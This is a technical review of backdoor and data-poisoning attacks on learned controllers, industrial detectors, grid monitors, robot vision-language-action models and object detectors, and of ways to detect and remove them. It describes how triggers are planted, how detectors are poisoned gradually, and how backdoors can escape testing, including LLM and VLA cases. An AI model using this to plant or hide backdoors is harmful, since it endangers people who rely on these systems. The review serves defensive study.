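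In simulation, this defence gave the cruise-control LQR a frequency response close to that of a clean controller, and the attacker could no longer cause crashes. The guarantee holds only if no recorded value was altered by more than ε, and the engineer has to choose ε without knowing what the attacker did. A larger ε covers more attacks but restricts the controller more, and for a large enough ε there may be no controller that satisfies the condition. The calculation also treats the car as a linear system, although real tyres and brakes behave only approximately linearly.

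### Detectors that retrain on plant data

Much of the industrial research concerns monitors. One common design is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of sensor readings and then tries to reconstruct them. It learns how the readings normally relate to each other, such as how the flow into a tank relates to the rise in its level. When a reading breaks these relations, the reconstruction is poor and the monitor raises an alarm. If the monitor retrains on recent plant data, an attacker who controls a sensor can gradually change which readings it treats as normal.

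*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested this on recordings from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant built for research in Singapore. The recordings contain 51 sensor and actuator signals over seven days of normal running and four days of staged attacks. In a typical attack, a level sensor reports that a full tank is nearly empty, so the pumps keep filling it until it overflows. The paper assumes an attacker who knows everything about the detector but can only falsify sensor readings, which reach both the plant's controller and the detector. The detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm, so each poisoned reading must also avoid raising one.

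Kravchik and Shabtai found no poisoning that worked against the detector for six of the ten attacks they tested, even after they made the false readings much less extreme. They could hide reduced versions of the other four. Adding two related sensors to the model blocked three of these. In the fourth, the false readings were already below the alarm threshold, and lowering the threshold blocked the poisoning. The researchers concluded that physical relations between sensors make such detectors hard to manipulate. An attacker has little freedom to choose a false level that must agree with the inflow, the outflow and the state of a valve.

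A year later, two of the same researchers reached a nearly opposite result. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested seven SWaT attacks against the same type of detector. The simpler of their two methods moves the false readings towards the target in steps, retraining the detector after each one. The outcome depended on how many successive readings the detector examined together:

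| Readings examined together | Attacks hidden | Poisoned samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1–11 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1–31 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4–35 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5–39 |

The 2021 paper doesn't discuss the 2020 result, but the two experiments differed in several ways. The 2020 study used the false readings from the recorded attacks, many of them far outside the range of the detector's training data. The 2021 study simulated the attacks by applying similar changes to normal data, because the true readings during the real attacks were unavailable. It also changed the detector's output layer and retraining procedure. Any of these changes could have made poisoning easier, so the 2020 result is not good evidence that autoencoder detectors resist poisoning in general.

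The attack would be slow in practice. The experiments retrained the detector after each poisoned sample, so an attack that needed 19 samples would take more than four months at a plant that retrained weekly. Kravchik and colleagues acknowledge that in that time, natural changes in the plant could undo the poisoning, or an operator might notice. Both studies also used recorded data, which doesn't include a running plant's reaction to the false readings. The controller would respond to each slightly false level by filling or draining the real tank a little, and other sensors would register the change.

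Kravchik and colleagues tested three countermeasures:

- **Lower alarm threshold:** The attacker needed more samples, and some attacks failed. On the SWaT data, the threshold could fall from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms.
- **Longer sequences of readings:** These also made poisoning harder, and reduced the detector's overall score by only 2–4%.
- **Two detectors in parallel:** One examined short sequences and the other long ones, and either could raise the alarm. On artificial signals, the attacker needed 62 samples to deceive both, compared with 8 and 5 to deceive each one alone.

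These poisoned detectors learn to accept the particular false readings that the attacker plans to use, so strictly speaking they have no separate trigger.

### Faults and forecasts in power grids

A more recent paper, *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026), describes a power-grid monitor with a backdoor that has a true trigger. Jean and Kuniyilh simulated faults on a standard test network with 123 connection points. Their model compares electrical measurements with short written descriptions of possible faults and picks the closest match. When the trigger is present, the backdoored model reports "no fault", so it could hide a dangerous voltage from the people who would correct it.

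The attack worked when poisoned samples made up 10% of the training data, and higher shares made it more effective. The model's accuracy on clean data fell from 87% to 84%. A buyer with a clean model for comparison might notice the drop, but few buyers would have one. Even the clean model was wrong about one time in eight, so operators would already be used to missed faults and might not suspect an attack.

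The attacker needs a great deal of access. They must train a second neural network alongside the monitor to produce the trigger, which consists of small changes to the measurements. They must then run this second network on compromised equipment in the grid whenever they want to hide a fault. An attacker with that much control over live measurements could perhaps replay old readings from a healthy grid instead, without any backdoor. The backdoor's advantage is that the changes can be smaller, which matters if another system also checks the measurements. Jean and Kuniyilh did not compare the two approaches.

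Grid operators also use learned forecasts of demand and generation to decide how to run their networks. *Mind the Intention* (2026) describes GridTroj, a backdoor in such a forecasting model. The attacker adds training samples that contain a trigger and altered target values, chosen to disrupt the network's operation and not just to make the forecast inaccurate. A wrong forecast can raise costs or push voltages outside their limits. Operators have more time to correct a backdoored forecast than a backdoored controller, because they can compare the forecast with actual demand as it develops.

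### Robots that fail when they see a mug

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. *BadVLA* (2025) presents one of the first backdoors in such models. The attacker first trains the image-processing part so that a picture containing the trigger produces very different internal signals from the same picture without it. The attacker then trains the rest of the model only on clean examples, so it never learns to handle the unusual signals. When the trigger appears, the arm starts its task normally, then drifts off course and fails. The attacker cannot choose what the arm does instead.

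The researchers tested OpenVLA, an open-source model, on four sets of simulated household tasks. The triggers were a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. They computed attack success as

min(1, (1 − s₁/c₁) · s₀/c₀)

where s₁ and s₀ are the backdoored robot's task success rates with and without the trigger, and c₁ and c₀ are the same rates for a clean robot. In one test with the stick, the backdoored robot completed 93.3% of tasks without the trigger and 5.0% with it, while the clean robot completed 96.7% in both cases. The formula gives (1 − 5.0/96.7) × 93.3/96.7, or 91.5%. Averaged over the task sets, the rates were 98.3% for the block, 97.8% for the mug and 96.1% for the stick.

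These results are closed-loop, since each movement changed the simulated camera's next image. But they measure failed household tasks, and the formula counts an arm that misses a cup the same as one that swings into a person, though only the second is dangerous.

BadVLA assumes an attacker who controls the training process, such as a company that trains models for a fee. The researchers also tried ordinary data poisoning by adding examples that paired the trigger with random movements. The resulting robot failed every task, with or without the trigger. Random movements are a poor thing to teach, however, and later data poisoning attacks on robots have succeeded with better examples. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) separates attacks that manipulate training, including BadVLA, from attacks that need only poisoned data.

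GoBA, short for goal-oriented backdoor attack, is of the second kind. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the attacker supplies training examples in which ordinary physical objects accompany harmful movements, and needs no access to the model once it is in use. GoBA gives the robot a new goal. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting such backdoors, illustrates this with a robot that should put soup and tomato sauce in a basket. When the trigger, a box labelled as toxic, is present, the robot picks up and carries the box instead. Its movements remain smooth and purposeful, so a bystander might assume that someone had given it a different instruction. In the same task, another attack, DropVLA, made the gripper open at the wrong moment.

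An attacker can gain this kind of control by poisoning a small amount of training data. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports that poisoning 1% of the training data made a simulated robot do what the attacker wanted in 86.4% of trials with the trigger. The researchers also redirected a physical arm.

Backdoors can also enter a robot through its language model. The survey describes a poisoned model that translates conversational requests into commands for ROS 2, a widely used robot software system. Wording in the request triggers the backdoor and alters the commands, so the attack doesn't require an object in front of a camera.

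### Whether further training removes a robot backdoor

Evidence conflicts on whether BadVLA survives a buyer's fine-tuning. In the original tests, researchers fine-tuned backdoored models on new sets of tasks and measured attack success rates of 71% to 100% on those tasks. When Zhou and colleagues tested BadVLA after clean fine-tuning, they measured an average success rate of 31.7% in simulation. Their own attack, which uses objects such as a blue mug as triggers, reached 95.3% in the same tests.

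Zhou and colleagues object that BadVLA assumes an attacker who can influence the buyer's fine-tuning. Their own backdoor sits in parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes, but this can't fully explain the gap, because BadVLA's response to the trigger also begins in the image-processing part. Another possible reason is that BadVLA relies on unfamiliar signals disrupting the rest of the model, and further training may make it less sensitive to them, whereas Zhou and colleagues trained the model to perform a specific harmful action. Neither paper tests this explanation.

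The BadVLA model was still unsafe after fine-tuning. In one set of tasks, it succeeded 92.4% of the time without the trigger and only 54.0% with it. A buyer who fine-tuned the model and then tested it without the trigger would have no reason to suspect that a mug on the table could cause such a drop.

The 1% attack in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* weakened slowly under clean fine-tuning. Its success rate fell from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 steps and to 73.4% after 5,000. The robot also became slightly worse at its normal tasks, so part of the decline may be due to clumsier movement overall rather than a weaker backdoor. Blurring or compressing the camera images had a similarly limited effect.

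### Getting a trigger into a closed plant

Results from cars and robots may not apply well to industrial sites, because a car passes hundreds of strangers a day who could be carrying a trigger, while few strangers get near a fenced pumping station. Burbano and colleagues expect their attack to work on any controller tuned from data, including those in industrial automation, but they tested it only on vehicles. They write that in a closed environment the trigger would have to target internal sensor measurements.

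This makes a backdoor less attractive, because an intruder who can falsify a plant's sensors can often do damage without one. In the SWaT attacks, a false reading from one level sensor is enough to overflow a tank if nobody notices. Poisoning the detector beforehand would help the intruder avoid notice, and a controller that overreacts to one rhythm would let a small false signal have the effect of a large one. For either, the intruder would also need access, months or years earlier, to the data engineers used to build the component.

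The objection is strongest for a compact site with wired sensors and few visitors, but many industrial systems are more open. Kravchik and colleagues point out that sensors may be spread over a large area, far from the protected building that houses the controller, and that an attacker could replace or reprogram one. Electricity networks extend into customers' homes, where rooftop solar panels and car chargers affect the voltage that the grid's monitors measure. A warehouse robot handles goods from outside, so a delivery could contain its trigger.

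## Searching for a backdoor before deployment, with and without access to the model's weights

An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to expose a backdoor, so a tester has to search for one before installing a component. The tester's search options depend on how much of the component they can examine.

### Four levels of access

At the lowest level of access, a tester supplies inputs and sees only the final outputs. The next level adds the model's scores before software filters them. An object detector, for example, proposes many possible boxes for each image and then discards most of them. The third level adds the weights, which also give access to the model's internal signals. The fourth adds the training data.

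| Level | What a tester can examine | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Final outputs | Labels, boxes, paths or commands | Makers and most buyers; owners and regulators may see only how the machine moves |
| Scores before filtering | The model's confidence in every candidate | Makers, and buyers whose supplier exposes the scores |
| Weights | Every parameter and internal signal | Makers; buyers if the contract allows it; anyone, for an open-weight model |
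| Training data | Recordings and labels | Makers, except for data behind a base model from another organisation |

NVIDIA, for example, has the weights of Qwen3-VL, the base of its newer Alpamayo models, but presumably only Alibaba has all the training data. A plant operator who buys a controller with a built-in model may get neither weights nor scores. A regulator who tests a finished car on a track observes the model least directly, because the brakes and steering respond to many components at once.

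### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose a component fails on a share p of all inputs. The probability that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After a million independent tests without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million. Successive camera frames aren't independent, and at 30 frames a second, a million of them cover only about nine hours of driving.

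The bound also holds only for the conditions tested. If a trigger turns up by chance once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would take about three billion tests. The backdoored component would almost certainly pass the million tests, and the engineer's bound would be correct, since one in a billion is far below three in a million. But the attacker chooses when the trigger appears in service. Once someone sticks a yellow square on a stop sign, the chance that a backdoored recogniser misreads the sign could jump from almost zero to 90%.

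A tester also cannot try every possible trigger. A patch of three by three colour pixels can have 256²⁷, or about 10⁶⁵, patterns, not counting its position in the image. A practical search therefore needs hints, such as a small rise in the score for "speed limit" when a pattern partly matches the trigger. Many backdoors provide such hints because networks learn approximate patterns. The BadDreamer backdoor, for instance, responded strongly to riders in yellow and weakly to riders in blue.

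### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can, in theory, build an undetectable backdoor. In their definition, a dishonest trainer produces a model h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can take any input x and compute a slightly different input x′ that changes the model's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell h̃ from an honestly trained model h. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

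The main construction uses a digital signature, a string of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a matching public key. Software companies use signatures to prove that an update is genuine. Here the attacker builds a signature check into an ordinary model:

- h̃(x) = the attacker's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature
- h̃(x) = h(x), otherwise

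A signature with one wrong digit is as invalid as a random string, so a tester searching for a trigger cannot tell when they are close. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a tester who can query both the original and the backdoored model cannot feasibly find even one input on which they differ, because finding one would amount to forging a signature. Even a tester who has seen working triggers cannot make a new one. They also showed that such a backdoor can persist when the buyer trains the model further.

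This result covers any classifier, but only against a tester limited to queries. Someone who could read the network might notice the part that checks signatures. Two further results cover testers who can read the weights, but only for two simple types of model. In the first, random Fourier features, the software draws one layer of weights at random and fits the rest to the data. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient algorithm can then recognise the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. The second type is a network with a single hidden layer. Neither proof extends to the deep networks that cars use.

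These results rest on unproven assumptions. The query result needs only one secure signature scheme to exist. Cryptographers sometimes break individual schemes, but breaking one would only expose the backdoors built on it. It would not refute the theorem, and an attacker could switch to another scheme. The white-box results are more fragile because each depends on a particular family of problems being hard. The result for random Fourier features depends on certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and the result for the single-layer network depends on the problem of finding a sparse pattern hidden in noise. A fast algorithm for lattice problems in general would remove the guarantee for random Fourier features, though one that worked only on lattices with a special structure might not.

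The theorems also assume an attacker who controls the finished model or the random numbers used in training. A car owner who uploads false recordings controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues expect data poisoning to fall short of the white-box standard, because statistical methods can find the traces that poisoned examples leave. A network also seems unlikely to learn to check signatures from examples alone. The results therefore apply to dishonest suppliers and insiders much more than to people who can only contribute data. Ordinary poisoning may still be hard to detect, but these theorems don't rule out detecting it.

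A backdoor is also harder to trigger when the input must come through a physical sensor. In the paper's example of a bank's loan classifier, an applicant can type the trigger into the last digits of the requested amount. A camera would not reproduce such exact digits from a roadside sign. An attacker could print the trigger as something like a QR code, but it would be visible and the network would have to decode it. In a plant, an intruder who can edit the sensor data sent to a monitor avoids this problem.

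If inspection can't find a backdoor, a buyer can still try to prevent one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the supplier could provide a mathematical proof that it trained the model with the agreed algorithm and random numbers from the buyer. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. This approach also does little to help a buyer who relies on the supplier's expertise to choose the algorithm.

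### Searching with queries alone

Most published attacks use much simpler triggers than a signature, and a search can often find them. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that a buyer can run with one copy of an image classifier, a few clean images and no access to the weights or training data. The search tries to build a working trigger and flags the model as backdoored if it succeeds.

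The tester first chooses a type of trigger, such as a patch, a pattern blended into the whole image or a slight warping. The software starts with a random trigger of that type, adds it to the clean images and measures how often the model gives a particular wrong label. It then changes the trigger slightly and measures again. It keeps changes that make the wrong label more frequent and, early in the search, some that don't, so it is less likely to get stuck on a mediocre trigger.

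The plain attack success rate is a poor guide because it stays the same until an image actually changes label. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version:

smoothed rate = average of 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ)) over the clean images

Here δ is the model's score for the wrong label minus its highest score for any other label, and λ controls the smoothing. If a new trigger raises the score for "speed limit" from 0.2 to 0.3, the smoothed rate rises even though "stop" still has the highest score. The method therefore needs a score for every class, which a sealed product that outputs only the top label would not provide.

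The researchers tested the method on several thousand clean and backdoored classifiers, including 2,000 from a public competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge. They report many results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the two groups are perfectly separated. DeBackdoor scored 1 on all the competition models except those with patches on handwritten digits, where it scored 0.9. In those models, a patch can be large enough to redraw the digit.

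One set of results on traffic-sign classifiers gives detection rates, with false alarms in brackets:

| Effect of the backdoor | Patch | Blended pattern | Image filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sign gets one wrong label | 100% (0%) | 98% (0%) | 96% (4%) |
| One type of sign gets one wrong label | 100% (2%) | 76% (0%) | 74% (4%) |

The backdoors in the second row are closer to an attack that turns only stop signs into speed-limit signs. For two of the three trigger types, the search missed about a quarter of these backdoors.

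A buyer also can't tell from a perfect AUROC where to set the alarm threshold. Against one attack that adds faint noise to images, the search's best triggers had average smoothed rates of 59% to 99%, depending on the models, compared with 10–16% for clean models. Despite this gap, many of these backdoored models would fall below the 95% threshold that Popovic and colleagues used for warped images. In the search for warped images, clean models averaged as much as 48%. A suitable threshold therefore depends on the trigger type, and a buyer with only one model has no clean models to calibrate it.

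The search takes about a minute per label on one graphics processor. Checking a classifier with 43 types of sign takes roughly 45 minutes per trigger type, or about 30 hours if every pair of true and false labels is checked separately. A search of 10,000 steps on 32 images makes at least 320,000 queries for each label. That many queries are practical on a test bench but not for a regulator who tests a car by holding up signs in front of it.

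DeBackdoor can find only the types of trigger that its users have described to it, and Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software for this reason. Some unfamiliar triggers resemble a known type closely enough to be caught. In one test, the search found every model with a natural trigger, a green meadow behind a ram, and raised no false alarms. But no image template describes two cars passing at once, or a car ahead that speeds up and slows down in a regular rhythm. (Acero, which searched for dangerous manoeuvres directly, mostly missed the second of these.)

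### Using the boxes that a detector discards

DeBackdoor was tested only on classifiers, but cars also need to locate objects. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents DistScan, a method for finding backdoors in object detectors. It uses the candidate boxes that a detector produces before non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that removes weak and duplicate boxes.

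The idea is that a detector's candidates normally reflect how common each class was in its training data. Poisoning disturbs this balance, even in images without the trigger. DistScan runs the detector on clean images, counts the candidates in each class and compares their shares, P, with the class shares in the training data, Q. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), where M = (P + Q)/2

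The score is zero when the two sets of shares are identical. If the training data contained 50% cars, 30% pedestrians and 20% signs, a detector whose candidates were 48%, 31% and 21% would score about 0.0002, and one whose candidates were 30%, 30% and 40% would score about 0.03.

The researchers trained 288 object detectors of two designs on two public collections of photographs. A quarter were clean, and the rest had backdoors that affected whole scenes by mislabelling objects, making them disappear or filling the image with false ones. On average, DistScan correctly classified 96.99% of the models as clean or backdoored. Its detection rate ranged from 83% to 100%. It raised no false alarms in 11 of the 12 comparisons and wrongly flagged one of 18 clean models in the other. ODSCAN, an earlier method that tries to reconstruct the trigger, found none of these backdoors.

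These figures are probably better than a buyer would achieve. The researchers set the alarm threshold to whatever value gave the highest accuracy on the models they were testing, and they discarded backdoored models in which the attack had not worked well. They also tested only 18 clean models, and even no false alarms among 18 would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15%. On 360 further models, with other attacks and two additional detector designs, the average AUROC was 0.87.

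The method can also be sensitive to its settings. With one detector design, Faster R-CNN, the researchers had to use cropped pictures of single objects. Accuracy on one dataset fell from 96% to 68% with whole images, although whole images worked better for the other design. A tester therefore needs to know what kind of detector the product uses.

DistScan works without the weights, but it needs the candidate boxes and the class shares of the training data. A buyer would usually get both from the supplier, who may be the attacker. A dishonest supplier could report class shares that match the backdoored model. A supplier who knew about the test could also try to train the backdoor without disturbing the class balance.

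### Reading the weights

The largest test of detectors with access to weights was IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. In each round, NIST and its partners trained clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted software to tell them apart. The teams could not see the test models. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches.

**Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. The software calculates features such as the average weight, the largest weight and the singular values of each layer, then trains a second model to use them to tell backdoored models from clean ones. This is fast, but it needs a collection of similar models already known to be backdoored or clean. To check a large driving model this way, a company would have to train many copies of it, some with backdoors.

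**Trigger inversion** works backwards from a suspicious output to find an input pattern that causes it. DeBackdoor does this by querying the model, but a tester with the weights can calculate which change to the input would do most to produce that output. Trigger inversion takes more computing than weight analysis, and it works best when the trigger is small and always looks the same.

The table gives the AUROC ranges for one team's weight analysis and for three teams' trigger inversion. The rounds differed, so only large differences between the columns are meaningful.

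| Type of model | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | – | 0.61–0.93 |
| Object detectors | 0.75 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 0.95–0.99 | 1.00 |
| Malware and network-traffic detectors | 0.72–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |
| Smaller language models | 0.95 | 0.75–0.95 |
| Large language models | – | 1.00 |

The results for object detectors are the most relevant to cars, and on those models trigger inversion did much better than weight analysis. Weight analysis becomes less effective as models grow, because many small changes spread over a large network can add up to a strong backdoor. It also made some mistakes with very high confidence. In the hardest malware round, its cross-entropy (an error score where lower is better) was 0.97, whereas answering "50% likely" for every model would have scored 0.69.

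The perfect scores on large language models came from rounds that used seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, with fixed sentences as the triggers and target outputs. One successful method, BAIT, searched for the target output instead of the trigger, because a backdoored model assigns unusually high probability to each next word of its target once it is given the first. Despite these scores, Reese and colleagues call the security of large language models an unsolved problem, because a trigger can also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They also list models above seven billion parameters among the areas that TrojAI did not cover, and Alpamayo 2 Super descends from a model with 32 billion.

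Detectors also tended to learn patterns specific to one round. They worked well across different architectures and datasets, but changes in training settings such as the learning rate affected them strongly. A method that worked on images often needed substantial redesign for text. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, though the gains did not always carry over to new models.

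The teams made some progress in checking a model without a large reference collection. One of the more successful methods distilled the suspect model into several student models and compared them with the original. If the original was poisoned, the students differed from it in ways a statistical test could detect.

Someone with the training data can search it for poisoned examples. One method described by Popovic and colleagues groups training examples by the internal signals they produce in the model. Stop signs with a yellow square might form a separate group from real speed-limit signs, although both are labelled "speed limit". The maker could then remove the poisoned group and retrain the model. Some attacks are designed to evade such inspection by using poisoned examples with correct labels and no visible trigger. TrojAI largely excluded data inspection because many organisations acquire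 models without their training data.

### Natural trojans and false alarms

A search can find a working trigger in a model that nobody attacked. These triggers, called natural trojans, arise when a model learns a shortcut from ordinary data. If most pictures of cows in a training set show them on grass, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Popovic and colleagues found the same effect in clean traffic-sign classifiers. Their searches for triggers favoured one type of sign, apparently because small changes could make other signs resemble it.

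Where a weakness came from may not matter much for safety, because an attacker who discovers a natural trojan can use it in the same way as a planted one. An engineer therefore has good reason to fix either. But the origin matters a great deal to a buyer deciding whether to accuse a supplier of sabotage. Reese and colleagues say that statistical methods and tests with adversarial patches helped to distinguish natural trojans from planted ones, but they still list doing so reliably as an open problem.

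If backdoors are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even when its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one model in a thousand has a planted backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of backdoored models but also flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so only about one alarm in 54 would be genuine. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how common planted backdoors are in products. But the example suggests that an alarm should lead to a closer examination of the model before anyone concludes that it has a backdoor.

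### Removing a backdoor after finding it

Discarding a large model is expensive, so the later TrojAI rounds also tested repairs. Teams fine-tuned models on clean data, removed suspicious neurons or distilled the model into a new one. The programme scored the results with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

If a repair lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 90% to 9% and reduces ordinary accuracy from 90% to 88%, fidelity is 0.9 × 0.98, or 0.88. A repair that removes the backdoor by ruining the model scores low on this measure.

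Large language models proved difficult to repair. As of late 2024, the best entry had scored 0.52, roughly what a team would get by halving the attack success rate without reducing the model's ability. Reese and colleagues conclude that repairs can reduce the threat but that nobody can be certain a repaired model is clean.

### A backdoor in one of 10¹⁹ subnetworks

All of these searches assume that the tester has the model that will run in service. This is harder to guarantee with a SuperNet, a single set of weights that can contain up to 10¹⁹ overlapping smaller networks, or subnetworks. A machine can switch between subnetworks as conditions change, for example by using a slow, accurate one in a storm and a faster one in clear weather. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli et al., 2025) showed how to confine a backdoor mostly to one subnetwork.

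Ordinary poisoning doesn't achieve this because the subnetworks share weights. A backdoor planted in one spreads to the others, and a tester could find it in almost any of them. VillainNet counters this spread by training other subnetworks to ignore the trigger, with more emphasis on those that differ most from the target. The attacker must control the training and know how the machine chooses its subnetworks.

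The researchers tested two SuperNets on traffic signs and on small photographs of everyday objects, with a coloured square as the trigger. They summarise the success rate as about 99%, but in the targeted subnetworks it ranged from 75.0% to 99.9%. The two lowest rates, 75.0% and 80.7%, were on traffic signs. Most of the other subnetworks they checked responded to the trigger at about the rate expected by chance, with exceptions that included one success rate of 72.3%.

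To estimate the effort needed to find the backdoor, Oygenblik and colleagues sampled 1,000 subnetworks from each poisoned SuperNet and counted those with an unusually high attack success rate. If 4 of the 1,000 had such a rate, a tester would need to examine 250 on average to find one. The average across 12 versions of the attack was 66, compared with one for ordinary poisoning, and the paper's claim that detection takes 66 times the effort is based on this comparison. The figures ranged from 15 to 250, and half were below 30. Three of the 12 versions left out the method's main feature, the weighting by difference, and without them the average is about 71.

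Even these figures may be too low. Finding one of those 4 in 1,000 takes 250 samples on average, but a tester would need about 750 to be 95% sure of finding one. More importantly, the researchers used the trigger to identify the unusual subnetworks, and a real tester would not have it. In the 250-sample case, the trigger worked at most 11.1% of the time in any sampled subnetwork, compared with 99.4% in the target. A search like DeBackdoor, which looks for triggers that nearly always work, would probably judge every sampled subnetwork clean.

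A buyer who knows which subnetworks the machine can select needs to test only those, because a backdoor in a subnetwork that never runs can do no harm. If a car switches between five subnetworks, the buyer can scan all five and have the software block the rest, which is much better than random sampling. This becomes impractical if the machine can choose freely among millions. Oygenblik and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example of where SuperNets could be useful, but none of the driving systems that Waymo, Tesla, Mobileye, NVIDIA and XPENG have described is known to use one.

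## Monitoring and overriding a component in operation

Searches before deployment may miss a backdoor in a component, so operators also need protection while the machine is running. They can monitor the component for signs of a fault. They can also install an independent safety function that overrides the component when a measurement crosses a safety limit, whatever the cause.

### What the outputs reveal

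An operator who sees only outputs can notice an impossible value, a sudden change or a conflict with another source. Many backdoors produce none of these. If a trigger makes a detector miss a pedestrian, the output is the same as for an empty crossing. If a backdoored monitor hides a fault, the screen shows "normal", as it usually does. A false detection is easier to notice, because the car brakes for something the passengers can't see.

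The simplest check is a limit on the component's output. CISA and its partners advise plants to set safe operating bounds, and thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI. In a simulated attack by Burbano and colleagues, a backdoored car sped up to 100 kilometres an hour. If the driver had set a cruising speed of 80, a cap at that speed would have prevented much of the overshoot. But a limit cannot catch a wrong output within the normal range, such as a false report that there are no pedestrians.

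Checks over time compare each output with earlier ones. A pedestrian who was at the kerb a tenth of a second ago cannot have vanished, so tracking software can keep them on its list for a few frames after the detector loses them. This doesn't help if the trigger hides the pedestrian from the first frame onward. Software that looks for a repeating pattern may also recognise it too late. In the cruise-control example, the crash came soon after the 12-second mark, when the attacker had completed little more than one cycle of slowing down and speeding up.

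A second model or sensor can supply information that the first one missed. If a radar reports an object ten metres ahead and the camera's detector reports nothing, software can register the conflict even though each output is plausible on its own. With only two sources, however, the software cannot tell which is wrong, and braking at every conflict would cause needless stops. A third source would allow a majority vote. Comparing models may still fail if developers adapted them from the same base model, because they may all have the same backdoor and miss the same pedestrian.

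Physical laws are most useful in plants, where a few equations tie many readings together. For a tank with base area A and level h, the change in volume over a time Δt must equal the inflow minus the outflow:

A·Δh = (inflow − outflow)·Δt

Suppose a tank has a base area of 10 square metres, and sensors report an inflow of 20 litres a second and an outflow of 5. The level should rise by 9 centimetres a minute. If the reported level stays constant for five minutes instead of rising by 45 centimetres, at least one sensor is wrong or the tank is leaking. Poisoned training data cannot alter this calculation, although an attacker who controlled the level, inflow and outflow sensors could falsify their readings consistently.

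Many industrial monitors learn such relations from data instead. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) calls these monitors model-free detectors, and calls those that use equations describing the process model-based. It lists three properties that a detector can check: whether different sensors agree, whether each reading follows from earlier ones, and whether a sensor's average and noise are typical. Simple false signals deceived three of the four model-free detectors tested in the paper, so training on plant data does not guarantee that a detector has learned the physics.

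These checks protect people only if someone or something can respond in time. CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

### TRACE, a test for triggers in camera images

A monitor can also examine the inputs. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, which looks for triggers in images while an object detector is in use. TRACE alters each image in many ways, runs the detector on every version and measures how much the results vary. It needs the detector's confidence score for each object, but not the weights or training data.

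Some triggers make a detector report an object that isn't there. TRACE finds these triggers by blending faint pictures of other scenes into the image. Detectors rely partly on context, so their confidence in an ordinary object, such as a surfboard, varies with the background. Their confidence in a trigger hardly changes, because training on poisoned examples made them respond to it in any setting.

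Other triggers make real objects disappear. For these triggers, TRACE pastes small pictures of a stop sign at different places in the image, since detectors usually recognise stop signs wherever they are. The detector's confidence in the sign drops sharply near such a trigger. When the sign covers the trigger, the missing objects can reappear.

TRACE combines the two measurements into one score:

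score = σ(F) − σ(B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

B is the lowest variance in confidence across the backgrounds among the objects in the image. F is the variance of the results as the stop sign moves. A low B or a high F raises the score, and TRACE flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. Real stop signs would also have a low B, so the software first excludes objects that closely match a reference picture of their class.

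The researchers tested seven attacks on three detector designs and three image collections. This gives the 63 backdoored models that they cite in their conclusion, although their results section mentions 42. They report AUROC and the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that contain a trigger) with recall (the share of images with triggers that TRACE flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

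The table shows averages over the seven attacks for four of the combinations.

| Detector | Images | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | Traffic signs | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| YOLOv5 | Everyday scenes | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Faster R-CNN | Everyday scenes | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| DETR | Everyday scenes | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Detector Cleanse, an earlier method for object detectors, had F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.68 in the same tests. Several methods from image classification did little better than chance. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) likewise warns that many defences for classifiers degrade or fail when applied directly to detectors.

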